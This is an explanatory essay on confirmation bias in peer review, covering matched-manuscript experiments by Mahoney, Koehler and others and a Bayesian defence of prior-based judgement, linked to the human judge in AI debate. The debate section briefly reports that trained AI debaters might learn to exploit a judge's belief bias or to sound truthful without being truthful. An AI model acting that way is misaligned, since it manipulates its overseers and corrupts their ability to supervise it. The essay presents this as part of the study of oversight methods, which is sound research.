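# Confirmation bias among scientists and expert reviewers evaluating studies

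## Prior beliefs, study quality and the judge in an AI debate

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out evidence that fits one's existing beliefs, and to trust it more or rate it more highly than evidence that doesn't. It is a problem for scientists because their job is to weigh evidence. Before a journal publishes a study, its editor sends the manuscript to a few specialists in the field, called referees or reviewers, who report on its quality and recommend whether to accept it. This process, known as peer review, relies on referees to judge how well a study was done regardless of whether they agree with its findings. AI safety researchers now have a similar worry about the person who judges a debate between two AI systems arguing opposite sides of a question.

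For *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) wrote a short manuscript and sent different versions of it to real referees to see whether their grades would match. The manuscript was about whether rewarding preschool children for an activity reduces their own interest in it once the rewards stop. One group of children earned toy prizes for solving puzzles, two comparison groups did not, and observers recorded what all of them chose to play with weeks later. Two versions described this same procedure, but the rewards looked beneficial in one and harmful in the other because Mahoney had swapped the labels and data of two curves in the graph.

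Mahoney's referees used an ordinary review form. They graded the relevance of the topic, the methodology, the presentation of the data, the discussion and the scientific contribution, each from "poor" to "good", and then chose a recommendation between acceptance and rejection. Some of those grades may reasonably depend on what the study found. On the usual view, the grade for methodology should not, because the researchers decided how to form the groups, what to compare and who would score the children's play before they had any results. Mahoney argued that if the question is relevant and the method adequate, the result should interest other scientists whatever it is. Readers also use the quality of the methods to decide how far to trust a result, so a referee who grades the methods by the result has assumed what the study set out to test.

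### What one low grade can mean

Suppose another copy reports that the rewards made no difference, and a referee who thinks that rewards raise children's interest grades its methods "marginal". Her prior belief, meaning what she thought about the question and how firmly before she saw the study, may have led her to check the group sizes more carefully than she would have for a result she agreed with, which would be confirmation bias. Or she may have spent ten years setting up reward schemes in nurseries and badly want them to work. Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the wish to reach a particular conclusion, and it differs from relying on a prior belief. For example, a patient who expects bad news may distrust a reassuring test without wanting it to be wrong.

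Her opinion of rewards may also have nothing to do with it. Positive-outcome bias is a preference for studies that report an effect over studies that report none, whatever the reviewer believes. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a digest from an association of science editors, describes an experiment in which Emerson and colleagues sent each of 210 reviewers one of two versions of a clinical trial. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was an effect or no difference, and reviewers scored the methods higher in the version with an effect. It is also possible that the methods of the reward study are marginal.

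A single grade isn't enough to tell these apart. Researchers can measure the agreement effect, which is the difference in rated quality between a study that agrees with the rater's prior belief and an otherwise identical one that disagrees. If the referee who wrote "marginal" would have written "good" on the copy in which rewards worked, the difference between those two grades is an agreement effect. Measuring the effect doesn't identify its cause, which could be confirmation bias, motivated reasoning or, as some philosophers and statisticians would add, sensible doubt about an unlikely finding.

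### How a matched-manuscript experiment works

A reviewer's first reading of a paper would influence a second, so experimenters compare groups of reviewers. In a matched-manuscript experiment, they randomly assign reviewers to versions of one paper that have the same introduction, methods and bibliography but different results. They usually hide the author's name. Random assignment spreads harsh and lenient reviewers across the versions, so a clear gap between the average grades for methods must come from the results or from chance.

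The experiment also needs referees of both opinions. Mahoney recruited his from the guest reviewers of one journal that championed reward-based methods, and assumed that they shared its outlook. If such a panel grades the methods lower in the version with the unwelcome result, the result has affected the grades, but disagreement may not be the reason. The result might seem odd to any reader, or inconsistent with the procedure described. Adding referees who hold the opposite view would help distinguish these explanations, because anything that all readers dislike about one version lowers its grades in both groups, while an agreement effect leads each group to favor the version that supports its own view.

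The best-known demonstration, *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979), used lay people. Its subjects were 48 undergraduates, half of them firm supporters of the death penalty and half firm opponents. Guess and Coppock (2020), who later repeated the experiment, describe the original protocol. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared states, and the experimenters varied which design carried which finding so that neither side always had the better method. Students saw a card with the results, then a card with the method and its critics' objections, and rated how well the researchers had done the study on a scale from −8 to 8.

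| Mean rating of how well the study was done | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Study finding no deterrence | −1.6 | −0.3 |

Supporters preferred the study that agreed with their view by 3.1 points, and opponents preferred theirs by 1.8. The average, about 2.5 points, is the agreement effect. Supporters may have been more biased than opponents, or both groups may have found the deterrence study slightly better made. Testing only supporters would have given an estimate of 3.1 points for the agreement effect, and testing only opponents would have given 1.8.

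Lord and colleagues attributed the pattern to people accepting welcome evidence at face value and examining unwelcome evidence critically. The rating gaps have replicated well. Guess and Coppock gave the same materials to 118 people online in 2014 and found gaps of 3.2 and 2.8 points.

The other famous claim from 1979, which Lord and colleagues called attitude polarization, has held up less well. Both camps reported that the mixed evidence had made their views more extreme. Guess and Coppock object that the original design had no control condition. When they randomly varied how much evidence people received for each side, both supporters and opponents moved towards the evidence. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, go further and argue that even real polarization is consistent with an unbiased reading of the evidence. So a person can call a study poor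 and still shift somewhat towards its finding. This does little to help a journal, where the editor acts on the grade, but it matters more in an AI debate, where the judge's final belief is what counts.

### The current benchmark for lay judges

Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026), in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, tested the kind of arguments people meet on social media, not scientific studies. Participants recruited through the online platform Prolific first rated eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal, from "extremely false" to "extremely true". They then rated the quality of an argument for each claim. Good arguments gave strong statistical or causal evidence, while bad ones were circular or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. A separate group of 49 Americans, most of them Democrats, had compared the arguments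 side by side to confirm that the good ones looked better.

Participants rated good arguments higher, but their agreement with the claim affected their ratings roughly three times as much as quality did, according to Hedrih (2025), in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*. Asking for beliefs first might have prompted participants to use them, so in a second experiment half the participants rated the arguments before stating any belief. The order made no apparent difference.

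The third experiment, with nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, comes closest to a matched manuscript. For each topic, Deans-Browne and Singmann wrote inconsistent arguments, in which part of the evidence supported the claim and part opposed it. The left-leaning and right-leaning versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Participants on the left rated the left-leaning version higher and those on the right rated the right-leaning version higher, a result that differences in content can hardly explain.

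The three-to-one ratio compares the largest effect of belief with the largest effect of quality, and in their abstract Deans-Browne and Singmann conclude only that belief plays "at least as large a role". The ratio would presumably have been smaller if the bad arguments had been worse or the topics duller than abortion and guns. It is a benchmark for lay people rating short political arguments. Referees grade longer texts in a field they know, so the ratio can't be assumed to hold for them without evidence from referees.

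### AI debate and its dependence on the judge

Developers train many AI systems partly on human ratings of their answers. That works less and less well as the questions get harder, because a rater who cannot tell a correct answer from a persuasive wrong one will reward both. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a remedy. In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge, human or model, decides between them. The original game runs as follows:

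1. Both systems receive a question.
2. Each states its answer. (The 2018 rules let them choose the same one, but experimenters usually assign opposing answers.)
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the system that offered the most true and useful information.
5. One side's win is the other's loss, and training strengthens whatever wins.

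Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to recognise a good objection when a system raises it, without having to think of passports herself. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test in each setting.

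They support the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. A judge who can make only quick checks, and who sees one proposed answer with its justification, can settle problems in the class known as NP. With two perfect debaters taking turns, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go. However, the judge in this proof is an algorithm that has no opinion about the answer and never misjudges the last step. Their first experiment used a similar judge, an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit while two programs argued over which digit it was. The classifier's accuracy was 59.4% with randomly chosen pixels and 88.9% in debate.

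Irving and colleagues anticipated that a human judge's prior beliefs could distort a debate. One debater may open with a falsehood that the judge already believes. The other then has only a single line of argument to correct it, and that line may rest on premises that both systems accept but the judge does not. They call this danger belief bias, the tendency to evaluate an argument by one's prior beliefs instead of its logic, which is close to what the lay experiments measured. They also expected skilled debaters to learn to exploit the judge's bias in whichever direction helps them win. Because the verdicts serve as the training signal, a biased judge rewards both systems for telling her what she already thinks, which does more damage than one wrong answer.

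To learn whether a second debater adds anything, researchers need a comparison without one. They usually use consultancy, in which one AI system argues to a judge for an assigned answer, right or wrong. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, assigning the answer by coin flip so that the consultant defends the wrong one half the time. The judge and the consultant exchange messages until the judge is ready to decide. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues meant this setup to represent a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, where a single system may have learned to sound truthful without being truthful.

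Michael and colleagues used human debaters to stand in for future AI systems and found that judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. When GPT-4, a 2023 language model, took the debaters' role, they found no difference between the two. They deliberately removed prior belief from the experiment by asking about science-fiction stories that the judges had not read, and in 91% of debates the judge began within five percentage points of 50%. The ten-point advantage for debate therefore comes from judges who had almost no prior belief to overcome.

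*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is among the later studies that measured what lay judges believed before the debate started. Such trials can show an accuracy gap by prior belief, which is the difference in final accuracy between judges whose prior belief was right and judges whose prior belief was wrong. If 80% of the first group and 50% of the second end up with the correct answer, the gap is 30 percentage points. Debate could raise both figures without narrowing the gap.

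Irving and colleagues listed several remedies, including finding people who judge better and giving their votes more weight. Experts seem the obvious candidates because they can follow a technical argument and catch errors that a lay judge would miss, but they also hold firmer opinions about their own field and sometimes have a career invested in them. People disagree about whether using expert judges removes the problem of bias. Some psychologists say experts are as partial as anyone and grade a study's methods by whether they like its results. Others reply that doubting a surprising study is sound reasoning, because a result that conflicts with much earlier evidence is itself a sign that something may have gone wrong. Defenders of expertise hold that professional training protects experts' judgement, at least within their own field. Reformers of peer review trust only procedures, such as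 making referees grade a study's methods before seeing its results.

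## The view that experts grade a study's methods by its results

The case that experts are as partial as anyone rests mainly on a few experiments in which researchers sent invented studies to real specialists. The best known is by Mahoney, who already had a low opinion of scientists' reasoning. In an earlier survey, he and a colleague had found that most scientists strongly preferred experiments that could confirm a hypothesis. Over half did not recognise the basic rule of inference that a theory is false if something it predicts fails to happen. He and another colleague also compared the reasoning of 30 scientists with that of 15 Protestant ministers with relatively little education. Both groups tended to look for confirmation, but the ministers used disconfirming logic almost twice as often.

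Judging a paper in one's own field is very different from solving logic problems, so a scientist who does badly at them may still be a fair referee. To test that, Mahoney needed referees who believed they were doing an ordinary review.

### Mahoney's five versions

Mahoney picked 75 people from the 1974 guest reviewers of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which promoted applied behaviourism, the use of rewards and other consequences to change what people do. His manuscript on rewards and children's interest addressed a sensitive subject. Critics had begun to argue that rewarding children for classroom work undermines their own interest in it, which almost all behaviourists denied. An associate editor of the journal confirmed beforehand that the introduction and methods were acceptable by its standards. Mahoney then told the referees that the paper was for a volume on behaviour modification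 with a tight deadline, and that the editor would judge any missing parts separately. He randomly assigned each referee one of five versions, and 67 sent back a review.

| What the version contained | Referees | Methods | Data presentation | Scientific contribution | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards raised interest | 12 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Rewards lowered interest | 14 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
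| No results | 14 | 3.4 | – | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Ambiguous results, discussion in favour of rewards | 13 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Ambiguous results, discussion against rewards | 14 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

These are average scores from 0 to 6. Mahoney counted "poor" as 0, "marginal" as 2, "adequate" as 4 and "good" as 6. For the recommendation, 0 meant rejection, 2 acceptance after major revisions, 4 acceptance after minor revisions and 6 acceptance without changes. Referees who read that rewards had raised the children's interest rated the methods slightly better than adequate on average, while those who read the opposite rated the same methods only slightly better than marginal. The first group's average recommendation was between minor and major revisions, and the second group's was slightly less favorable than major revisions.

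Both of Mahoney's clear-cut versions reported an effect, equally large and in opposite directions, so positive-outcome bias can't explain why referees liked one better than the other. He called the version in which rewards lowered interest "negative", which a reader today might take to mean that it found no effect.

Referees who got the unwelcome result gave the relevance of the topic 4.9, close to the 5.2 from readers of the welcome version, so they did not mark down the whole manuscript. The gap in the grades for data presentation is harder to defend, since both groups looked at the same tables and graph, except that two sets of labels and data were swapped. The written comments also differed. One reader of the welcome version called it "a very fine study", while a reader of the unwelcome version found so many problems that it was "difficult to decide where to begin".

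These reviewers were not careless. Many reviews ran to several pages, one to almost 2,000 words, and one referee calculated an analysis of variance by hand on the invented data. Only four of the 57 who later answered a questionnaire had been somewhat suspicious.

Among the referees who saw clear-cut results, the grade for methods and the final recommendation correlated at .94. Mahoney suspected a halo effect, in which a reader forms one overall impression of a paper and grades everything on the form accordingly. The methods grade changed when only the results did, so it was not an independent judgement. The correlation alone doesn't show which judgement influenced the other, since a referee who takes methods seriously should base the recommendation largely on them.

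Referees who saw no results gave the methods 3.4, roughly halfway between the scores for the two clear-cut versions. That was 0.8 points lower than the score with the welcome result and 1.0 higher than the score with the unwelcome one. Neither difference is statistically reliable, so the experiment leaves open whether referees were too generous when they liked the result, too harsh when they didn't, or both. In their recommendations, however, referees who saw no results were about as generous as those who saw a welcome one (3.4 against 3.2), as if they had assumed that the results would turn out well. Mahoney suggested that journals might ask referees to judge relevance and methods without seeing the results, which is the idea behind results-blind review.

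### The typing error

The most striking evidence in the paper came from a mistake in the methods section, which said that the researchers had randomly divided eight children into groups of three. That is impossible. Mahoney had meant to write 12, the number given in the results table. Referees who saw results therefore had two chances to notice that something was wrong, one more than referees who saw none.

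Only 3 of the 12 referees (25%) with the welcome result mentioned the problem, against 10 of the 14 (71.4%) with the unwelcome one. Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about .047 that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven in either direction. This is just below the conventional significance limit of .05.

This is better evidence of how the bias might work than any of the ratings, because a referee can always defend a rating as an opinion, but the contradiction was there for everyone to see. The pattern fits the explanation that Lord, Ross and Lepper later gave for their students' ratings, since the unwelcome result got the closer reading. It also complicates the idea that bias is a fault in hostile readers. The referees who disliked the result did the better job here, while nine who read the welcome version passed an impossible procedure. An editor who wanted to find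 errors would have done well to choose referees likely to dislike the paper's result.

The evidence is fragile, however. If one more referee in the welcome group had noticed the error, the probability would have been about .11 and the difference would not have been significant. The other groups do not support the effect either. Of the referees given no results, 35.7% noticed the contradiction. Among those given ambiguous results, 53.8% noticed it when the discussion section favoured rewards and 28.6% when it opposed them. If disagreement made referees more likely to notice errors, those last two figures should be reversed. A chi-squared test across all five groups gives a probability of about .08, so the detection rates as a whole are only just compatible with chance.

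### How much weight the ratings can bear

The ratings of methods have a similar weakness. An overall test of whether the five averages differ by more than chance gave an F statistic of 1.35, which is far from significant. The significant result (t = 2.06) comes from comparing only the welcome version with the unwelcome one. Mahoney planned that comparison in advance, so it is legitimate, and a defender could fairly reply that the overall test is insensitive when only one of the differences matters. But he compared groups of about a dozen referees on five rating scales, so a result that only just passes the threshold for significance deserves caution.

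His estimate of the gap is also less precise than it appears. He gives a confidence interval of 0.34 to 3.78 points for the difference in methods grades. That interval is centered on the t statistic, 2.06, but it should be centered on the difference itself, 1.8. Shifting it to the correct center gives a range of about 0.1 to 3.5 points. The data are therefore compatible with any bias from one too small to matter to one larger than half the scale.

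The scores for the ambiguous versions are a different problem for this view. Mahoney drew the curves so that the rewarded children could look better or worse depending on whether a reader looked at the line's height or its slope, and wrote one discussion for each reading. If referees had graded by whether they agreed with the conclusion, the discussion that defended rewards should have scored higher. Instead it scored slightly lower than the other discussion, with 2.5 against 2.7 for methods and 0.5 against 1.4 for the recommendation. Both ambiguous versions scored about as low on methods as the version with the unwelcome result.

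Cicchetti (1993), in *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions*, summarized the experiment as showing a strong bias against both negative and mixed results. That description is accurate, but disliking mixed results is different from disliking results one disagrees with. Mixed results may even be a fair reason to think less of a study's methods, because a well-designed study is supposed to give a clear answer.

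Mahoney never asked the referees what they believed, and at least one did not share the outlook he had assumed. This referee, who had seen no results, wrote that the only ones worth publishing would be "if the performance of reinforcement Ss deteriorates", meaning if the rewarded children got worse. Mahoney had assumed that referees would find this result unwelcome. If others on the panel also welcomed it, the true effect of disagreement would be larger than the averages suggest, because those referees would have diluted it.

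The opposite error is also possible, because Mahoney recruited no opponents of behaviourism. Some of the 1.8 points may come from something about the second version that readers of any opinion would have found odd.

Mahoney also reported that referees hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement on methods, measured by intraclass correlation, was .03, although they had predicted .69. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that two referees' ratings of the same manuscript are no more alike than ratings of different manuscripts. Cicchetti thought the low agreement was probably genuine, because Mahoney had controlled the differences between manuscripts that make ordinary reviews hard to compare.

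But that control makes the figure a poor measure of agreement. An intraclass correlation rises when some manuscripts consistently get better grades than others, and in this experiment the methods were the same in all five versions. The correlation would have been about zero if the referees had ignored the results, and higher than it was if the results had swayed their methods grades more strongly. The .03 can be calculated from the F statistic of 1.35 and the size of the groups, so it is the same finding in another form.

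The spread of the grades is a better measure of the referees' disagreement than the .03. For methods, the standard deviation within each group was between 1.5 and 2.4 points, and adjacent categories on the form were two points apart. Referees who read the same pages often differed by a full category or more, so there was plenty of disagreement that the results can't account for.

Cicchetti describes a follow-up in which Mahoney and colleagues sent 68 volunteer referees of behaviourist journals a manuscript whose invented author either did or did not cite his own forthcoming papers. Referees rated the version with the self-citations as more innovative and more publishable. Whether the author's university was prestigious or unknown made no significant difference. Referees evidently respond to features of a paper that have little to do with its quality or their own beliefs, which is a reason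 not to treat every undeserved rating as confirmation bias.

### Referees from both sides

Two years before Mahoney's paper, Abramowitz and colleagues (1975) tested referees from both camps. They wrote two versions of a short report comparing the psychological well-being of student political activists and non-activists, and in the second they swapped the two labels throughout the results and discussion. They sent one version or the other to more liberal and less liberal referees, some of whom specialised in the area.

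The referees' politics sometimes influenced whether they thought the paper was publishable, but made almost no difference to how they rated it on specific criteria of scientific quality. Abramowitz and colleagues concluded that ego involvement, a reader's personal stake in the subject, contributes to editorial bias. That would make the bias closer to motivated reasoning than to simple reliance on a prior belief.

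This counts somewhat against the claim that experts grade methods by results. The results affected the referees' verdict but had little effect on their methods grades, whereas the halo effect that Mahoney described would have shifted both. The conditions differed from Mahoney's in ways that might matter. These referees thought they were helping to test a review form with fixed questions, so they knew they were taking part in some kind of research, and people who expect scrutiny may be more careful. Political leaning is also only a rough proxy for an opinion about activists' mental health. A liberal psychologist could easily have no view on the matter, and the "less liberal" referees were not necessarily conservative.

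Ernst, Resch and Uher (1992) came closer to referees' actual opinions by selecting referees according to the findings they had published on TENS, a treatment that sends a mild electric current through the skin to relieve pain. They approached 33 investigators, some of whom had published favourable results and some unfavourable ones, and 16 replied, eight from each side. The referees rated five qualities of a paper on TENS, and those who had published favourable results gave it higher ratings.

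This study reversed Mahoney's arrangement by keeping the paper the same and varying the referees. The paper's content therefore can't explain the difference, but the two groups of referees may have differed in more than their opinion. Perhaps investigators who get favourable results are more lenient in general, or use the same methods as the paper and so find less to object to. A second version with the opposite result would have distinguished these explanations from bias, because referees who were lenient for either reason would have been lenient towards both versions. And with only eight referees in each group and more than half of those invited not replying, a few strong personalities could have produced the whole effect.

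Investigators' published results also reflect what they have observed, not just their allegiance, so some of the difference between the camps may come from what they know. Someone who has tried a device on patients and seen it fail has evidence that the other side lacks. Ernst and colleagues concluded that editors should invite referees with differing views, which makes sense whichever explanation is right. Ernst and Resch returned to reviewer bias in a longer paper in 1994.

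### Astrology and homeopathy

The remaining experiments used claims that most scientists reject. Goodstein and Brazis (1970) gave psychologists the abstract of a study of astrology with either favourable or unfavourable results. Those who read the version with unfavourable results thought the study was better designed. This is evidence of confirmation bias only if psychologists are generally sceptical of astrology, and the experiment had no comparison group of believers.

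Forty years later Hergovich, Schott and Burger repeated the idea on a much larger scale, in *Biased Evaluation of Abstracts Depending on Topic and Conclusion* (2010). They recruited 711 psychologists online and, unlike Mahoney, asked them about the relevant belief. Each psychologist then judged one short abstract of a study that tried to predict 40 kinds of behaviour, such as drinking alcohol, dieting or going to parties. The abstracts differed in three ways:

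- The predictors were either astrological factors or the "Big Five", the broad personality traits that psychologists commonly measure (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience).
- The quality of the method was high, medium or low. In the astrology abstracts, the high-quality study had 187 students and three astrologers who rated each horoscope separately, and the low-quality one had 27 students and a single astrologer.
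- The predictors either worked or did not. When astrology failed, the main factors predicted 2 of the 40 behaviours, which is what chance alone should produce at the usual threshold. When it succeeded they predicted 15.

The psychologists filled in eight rating scales, from which Hergovich and colleagues derived one score for quality and one for appropriateness. The psychologists rated quality higher when the results did not support astrology, which is the outcome psychologists expect.

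This adds two things to Mahoney's experiment. First, the psychologists preferred a null result, so they can't have been favouring studies that find an effect. If anything, a preference for positive results would have hidden the bias. Second, the Big Five abstracts serve as a control, because a general preference for studies that fail, or for cautious conclusions, would have appeared with both topics.

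The abstracts were not perfectly matched, though, which shows how hard it is to change a study's results and nothing else. With 27 students, a correlation has to reach about .38 to be statistically significant. The low-quality abstract in which astrology succeeded lists seven correlations as significant, but five are well below that, down to .23. The version in which astrology failed has the same mistake, but it lists only two correlations. A psychologist who knew her statistics would have found more to object to in the successful version, and would have been right to mark it down. Comparing the two topics removes this problem to the extent that the Big Five abstracts contain the same errors, so the mismatch probably isn't the main explanation.

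Belief may also influence ratings of an abstract more than it influences a real review. A referee can go through the procedure, look at the tables and ask the author for more information, while a psychologist rating one page of text on a set of scales has little to go on except whether the claim sounds credible.

Resch, Ernst and Garrow (2000) used a complete short report and the largest group of medical reviewers. The report described an invented placebo-controlled trial of an appetite suppressant. In one version the remedy was hydroxycitrate, presented as an orthodox drug, and in the other it was homeopathic sulphur. Ernst explains in *Are reviewers biased against unconventional therapies?* that they found 398 reviewers through the medical database Medline and randomly assigned each to one version. Garrow, who edited a nutrition journal, sent the manuscripts out on its headed paper. One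 of his regular reviewers phoned to ask why some colleagues had received what looked like the same paper with slight differences, but the deception otherwise worked.

The reviewers rated the homeopathic trial as less important, with a median of 57% for the sulphur and 67% for the drug on a visual scale from 0 to 100%. The ratings overlapped a great deal, with the middle half running from about 30% to 73% for homeopathy and from 51% to 78.5% for the drug. The journalist Geoff Watts, who interviewed two of the researchers, reports that the reviewers also scored eight aspects of the paper, including its methodology, and that none showed a significant difference. Garrow told Watts that he was surprised the overall gap was so small, and thought that a sound trial of an unconventional treatment would have a good chance of acceptance.

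Resch, Ernst and Garrow changed the treatment and kept the findings the same, so their trial tested a slightly different question and should not count as a second failure to find the bias in methods grades. The reviewers were reacting to a subject they presumably distrusted, but the researchers had not selected them by their opinion of homeopathy.

The only grade that changed, the one for importance, is also hard to interpret. A reviewer may reasonably consider a drug more important than a remedy that few doctors would prescribe. But the lowest point on the scale was "trivial even if true", and an appetite-suppressing effect from homeopathic sulphur would not be trivial, since homeopaths typically dilute their remedies until little or nothing of the substance remains. A low mark for importance looks more like disbelief that reviewers had not expressed elsewhere on the form. Watts similarly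 suggests that reviewers who could find no specific fault followed a gut dislike.

A letter in The Scientist's *Biased Reviewers?* objected that Ernst had not considered whether there was any scientific reason to expect the unconventional treatment to work, and argued that examining such a paper more closely is not necessarily bias.

### What the experiments establish together

| Experiment | How the researchers knew the raters' views | Did they sample both sides? | Did grades for methods or quality shift? |
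|---|---|---|---|
| Goodstein and Brazis | Assumed from their profession | No | Yes |
| Abramowitz and colleagues | General political leaning | Yes, more and less liberal | Hardly |
| Mahoney | Assumed from the journal | No | Yes, in the planned comparison |
| Ernst and colleagues | Their own published results | Yes, eight a side | Yes |
| Resch, Ernst and Garrow | Assumed | No | No |
| Hergovich and colleagues | Questionnaire | No, they did not recruit by belief | Yes |

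In all six experiments, at least one of the experts' grades shifted in the direction one would expect from their presumed beliefs. The experiments involved psychologists and doctors, whole papers and single abstracts, and topics from classroom rewards to horoscopes. Chance could explain Mahoney's result or that of the 16 TENS investigators, but it is a less convincing explanation for all six results together. Journals may have been more willing to publish experiments that found bias than ones that did not, so the agreement among the six is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears.

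There is better evidence that a study's results bias referees' overall verdicts than that they bias referees' grades of its methods. When referees scored specific aspects of a paper, Abramowitz and colleagues and later Resch, Ernst and Garrow found little or no bias in those scores. The bias appeared in broad judgements of whether the paper was publishable or important. Detailed forms may make referees consider each part separately, or biased referees may find no specific fault to mark down and express their doubts in the overall verdict instead. The difference matters little to an author, because a biased verdict can still keep the paper out of print. It matters more for the claim that experts grade a study's methods by its results, because two of the four experiments that support the claim assumed their raters' opinions and another had only 16 raters.

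None of the six compares experts with lay people, either, so they can show that experts are partial but not that they are *as* partial as anyone else. That would require giving both groups the same study. The existing figures aren't comparable, because Mahoney's scale had only four steps and his figure comes from one camp on a subject he chose for its sensitivity. His gap of 1.8 points is 30% of his scale, and the average of about 2.5 points among the students who read about the death penalty is 16% of theirs, but this doesn't mean that referees are twice as biased as undergraduates.

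A study that recruited experts on both sides of a question, asked them what they believed, and gave each a version of the same full paper with one result or the other would answer most of these objections. This design has been clear since the 1970s, and Abramowitz and colleagues came nearest to it. One reason so few have tried it is that the experiment only works if referees don't know about it. Mahoney's referees mostly forgave him, though 13 of the 57 who answered his questionnaire reacted badly, chiefly to the deception. The editor of the journal that published the homeopathy trial objected in the same issue that editors and reviewers depend on trust. Garrow asked in reply how anyone could learn about peer review without some benign deception. Ernst and colleagues admitted that their study would have been impossible with informed consent.

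Even a perfect experiment of that kind would leave the objection that reviewers have good reason to doubt the methods behind an implausible result. A horoscope that predicts 15 kinds of behaviour and a sugar pill that suppresses appetite are unwelcome to most scientists, but they are also very unlikely to be real. When a psychologist reads that the stars predict who goes to parties, the likeliest explanation is that something went wrong in the study, and that should affect her opinion of its methods. Koehler took up this question in his experiments with scientists. The objection applies less well to Mahoney's referees, since whether rewards spoil children's interest was an open question in 1977 and neither answer was absurd. But they had spent years watching rewards work, or believed they had, and the unwelcome result may have looked almost as improbable to them as the horoscope.

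## The view that doubting a surprising study is sound reasoning

Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, found an agreement effect in two studies of scientists, meaning that they rated research more highly when it agreed with their prior beliefs. He concluded that judging research by one's prior beliefs may be defensible under the rules of probability, although he also gave arguments against it.

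The first study was a laboratory experiment with 297 advanced graduate students in the sciences. The agreement effect was larger among students with strong prior beliefs.

Koehler's second study used a real dispute over extrasensory perception. He wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, whose addresses he got from parapsychological and sceptical organisations. The blogger Ersby (2013), in *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs*, gives return rates of 38% and 30%, or roughly 74 and 39 people. Each respondent read a report of a ganzfeld experiment, a telepathy test in which a "receiver" relaxes with covered eyes and tries to perceive a picture that a "sender" elsewhere is looking at. In the report, the telepathy had either worked or failed, and the methods were either good or bad, depending on such things as how the experimenters randomised, how they separated sender and receiver,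 and whether the judges knew the right answer.

Both camps gave higher ratings to the study that supported their own view. Sceptics did so somewhat more than parapsychologists, but the difference (p < .10) fell short of the usual significance threshold. Only about 20 sceptics saw each result, and about two thirds of the people Koehler wrote to never answered. But unlike most of the earlier experiments, his had committed experts on both sides read matched reports.

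The written comments don't fully match the ratings. Most were negative, and the good study did not attract significantly fewer negative comments than the bad one. Sceptics criticised the good study less than the bad one, while parapsychologists criticised both about equally. So the sceptics, whose ratings depended more on the result, also wrote comments that better reflected the real flaws. Ersby suggests that sceptics who had given a low mark may have been unable to justify it in detail.

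In both studies, Koehler found a larger agreement effect for general judgements of quality than for specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. Abramowitz and colleagues, and later Resch, Ernst and Garrow, found a similar result.

### The argument in numbers

Slate Star Codex's *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* starts with an everyday example. A friend in Berkeley says a coyote walked past her house. The listener knows that coyotes live in the nearby hills and is not very surprised. If she reported a polar bear instead, the listener would wonder whether she had seen it correctly, even though her eyesight is the same in both cases.

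When a prediction fails in a study, the hypothesis may be false, or the equipment, sample or calculation may have been faulty, and the result alone doesn't show which. Philosophers call this Duhem's problem. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, argued that scientists can solve it by using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to work out how much to change their belief in each assumption involved.

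Take an expert who gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.9. She reads a study that has a 0.7 probability of being sound, judging by everything except its result. A sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time and a flawed one 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss. These numbers are invented, but they make the reasoning easy to follow. In 1,000 such cases, she should expect the following:

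| | Result agrees with her | Result disagrees with her |
|---|---|---|
| Sound study, hypothesis true | 567 | 63 |
| Sound study, hypothesis false | 7 | 63 |
| Flawed study, hypothesis true | 135 | 135 |
| Flawed study, hypothesis false | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 724 | 276 |

Of 1,000 such studies, 724 have results that agree with the referee, and 574 of those are sound, so agreement should raise her estimate of a study's soundness from 0.7 to 0.79. Only 126 of the 276 studies that disagree with her are sound, so disagreement should lower her estimate to 0.46. A matched-manuscript experiment, in which the methods sections are identical, would therefore show a large agreement effect even if she reasoned perfectly.

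A sound study agrees with an expert whose belief is *h* with probability 0.9*h* + 0.1(1 − *h*), while a flawed one agrees half the time. For the expert at 0.9, a sound study agrees with probability 0.82, so agreement is a sign of soundness. For a colleague at 0.5, sound and flawed studies are equally likely to agree, so his estimate that the study is sound should stay at 0.7 whatever the result. An expert whose belief is 0.7 would raise that estimate to 0.75 if the study agreed and lower it to 0.61 if it disagreed. For an expert at 0.99, the estimates would be 0.81 and 0.34.

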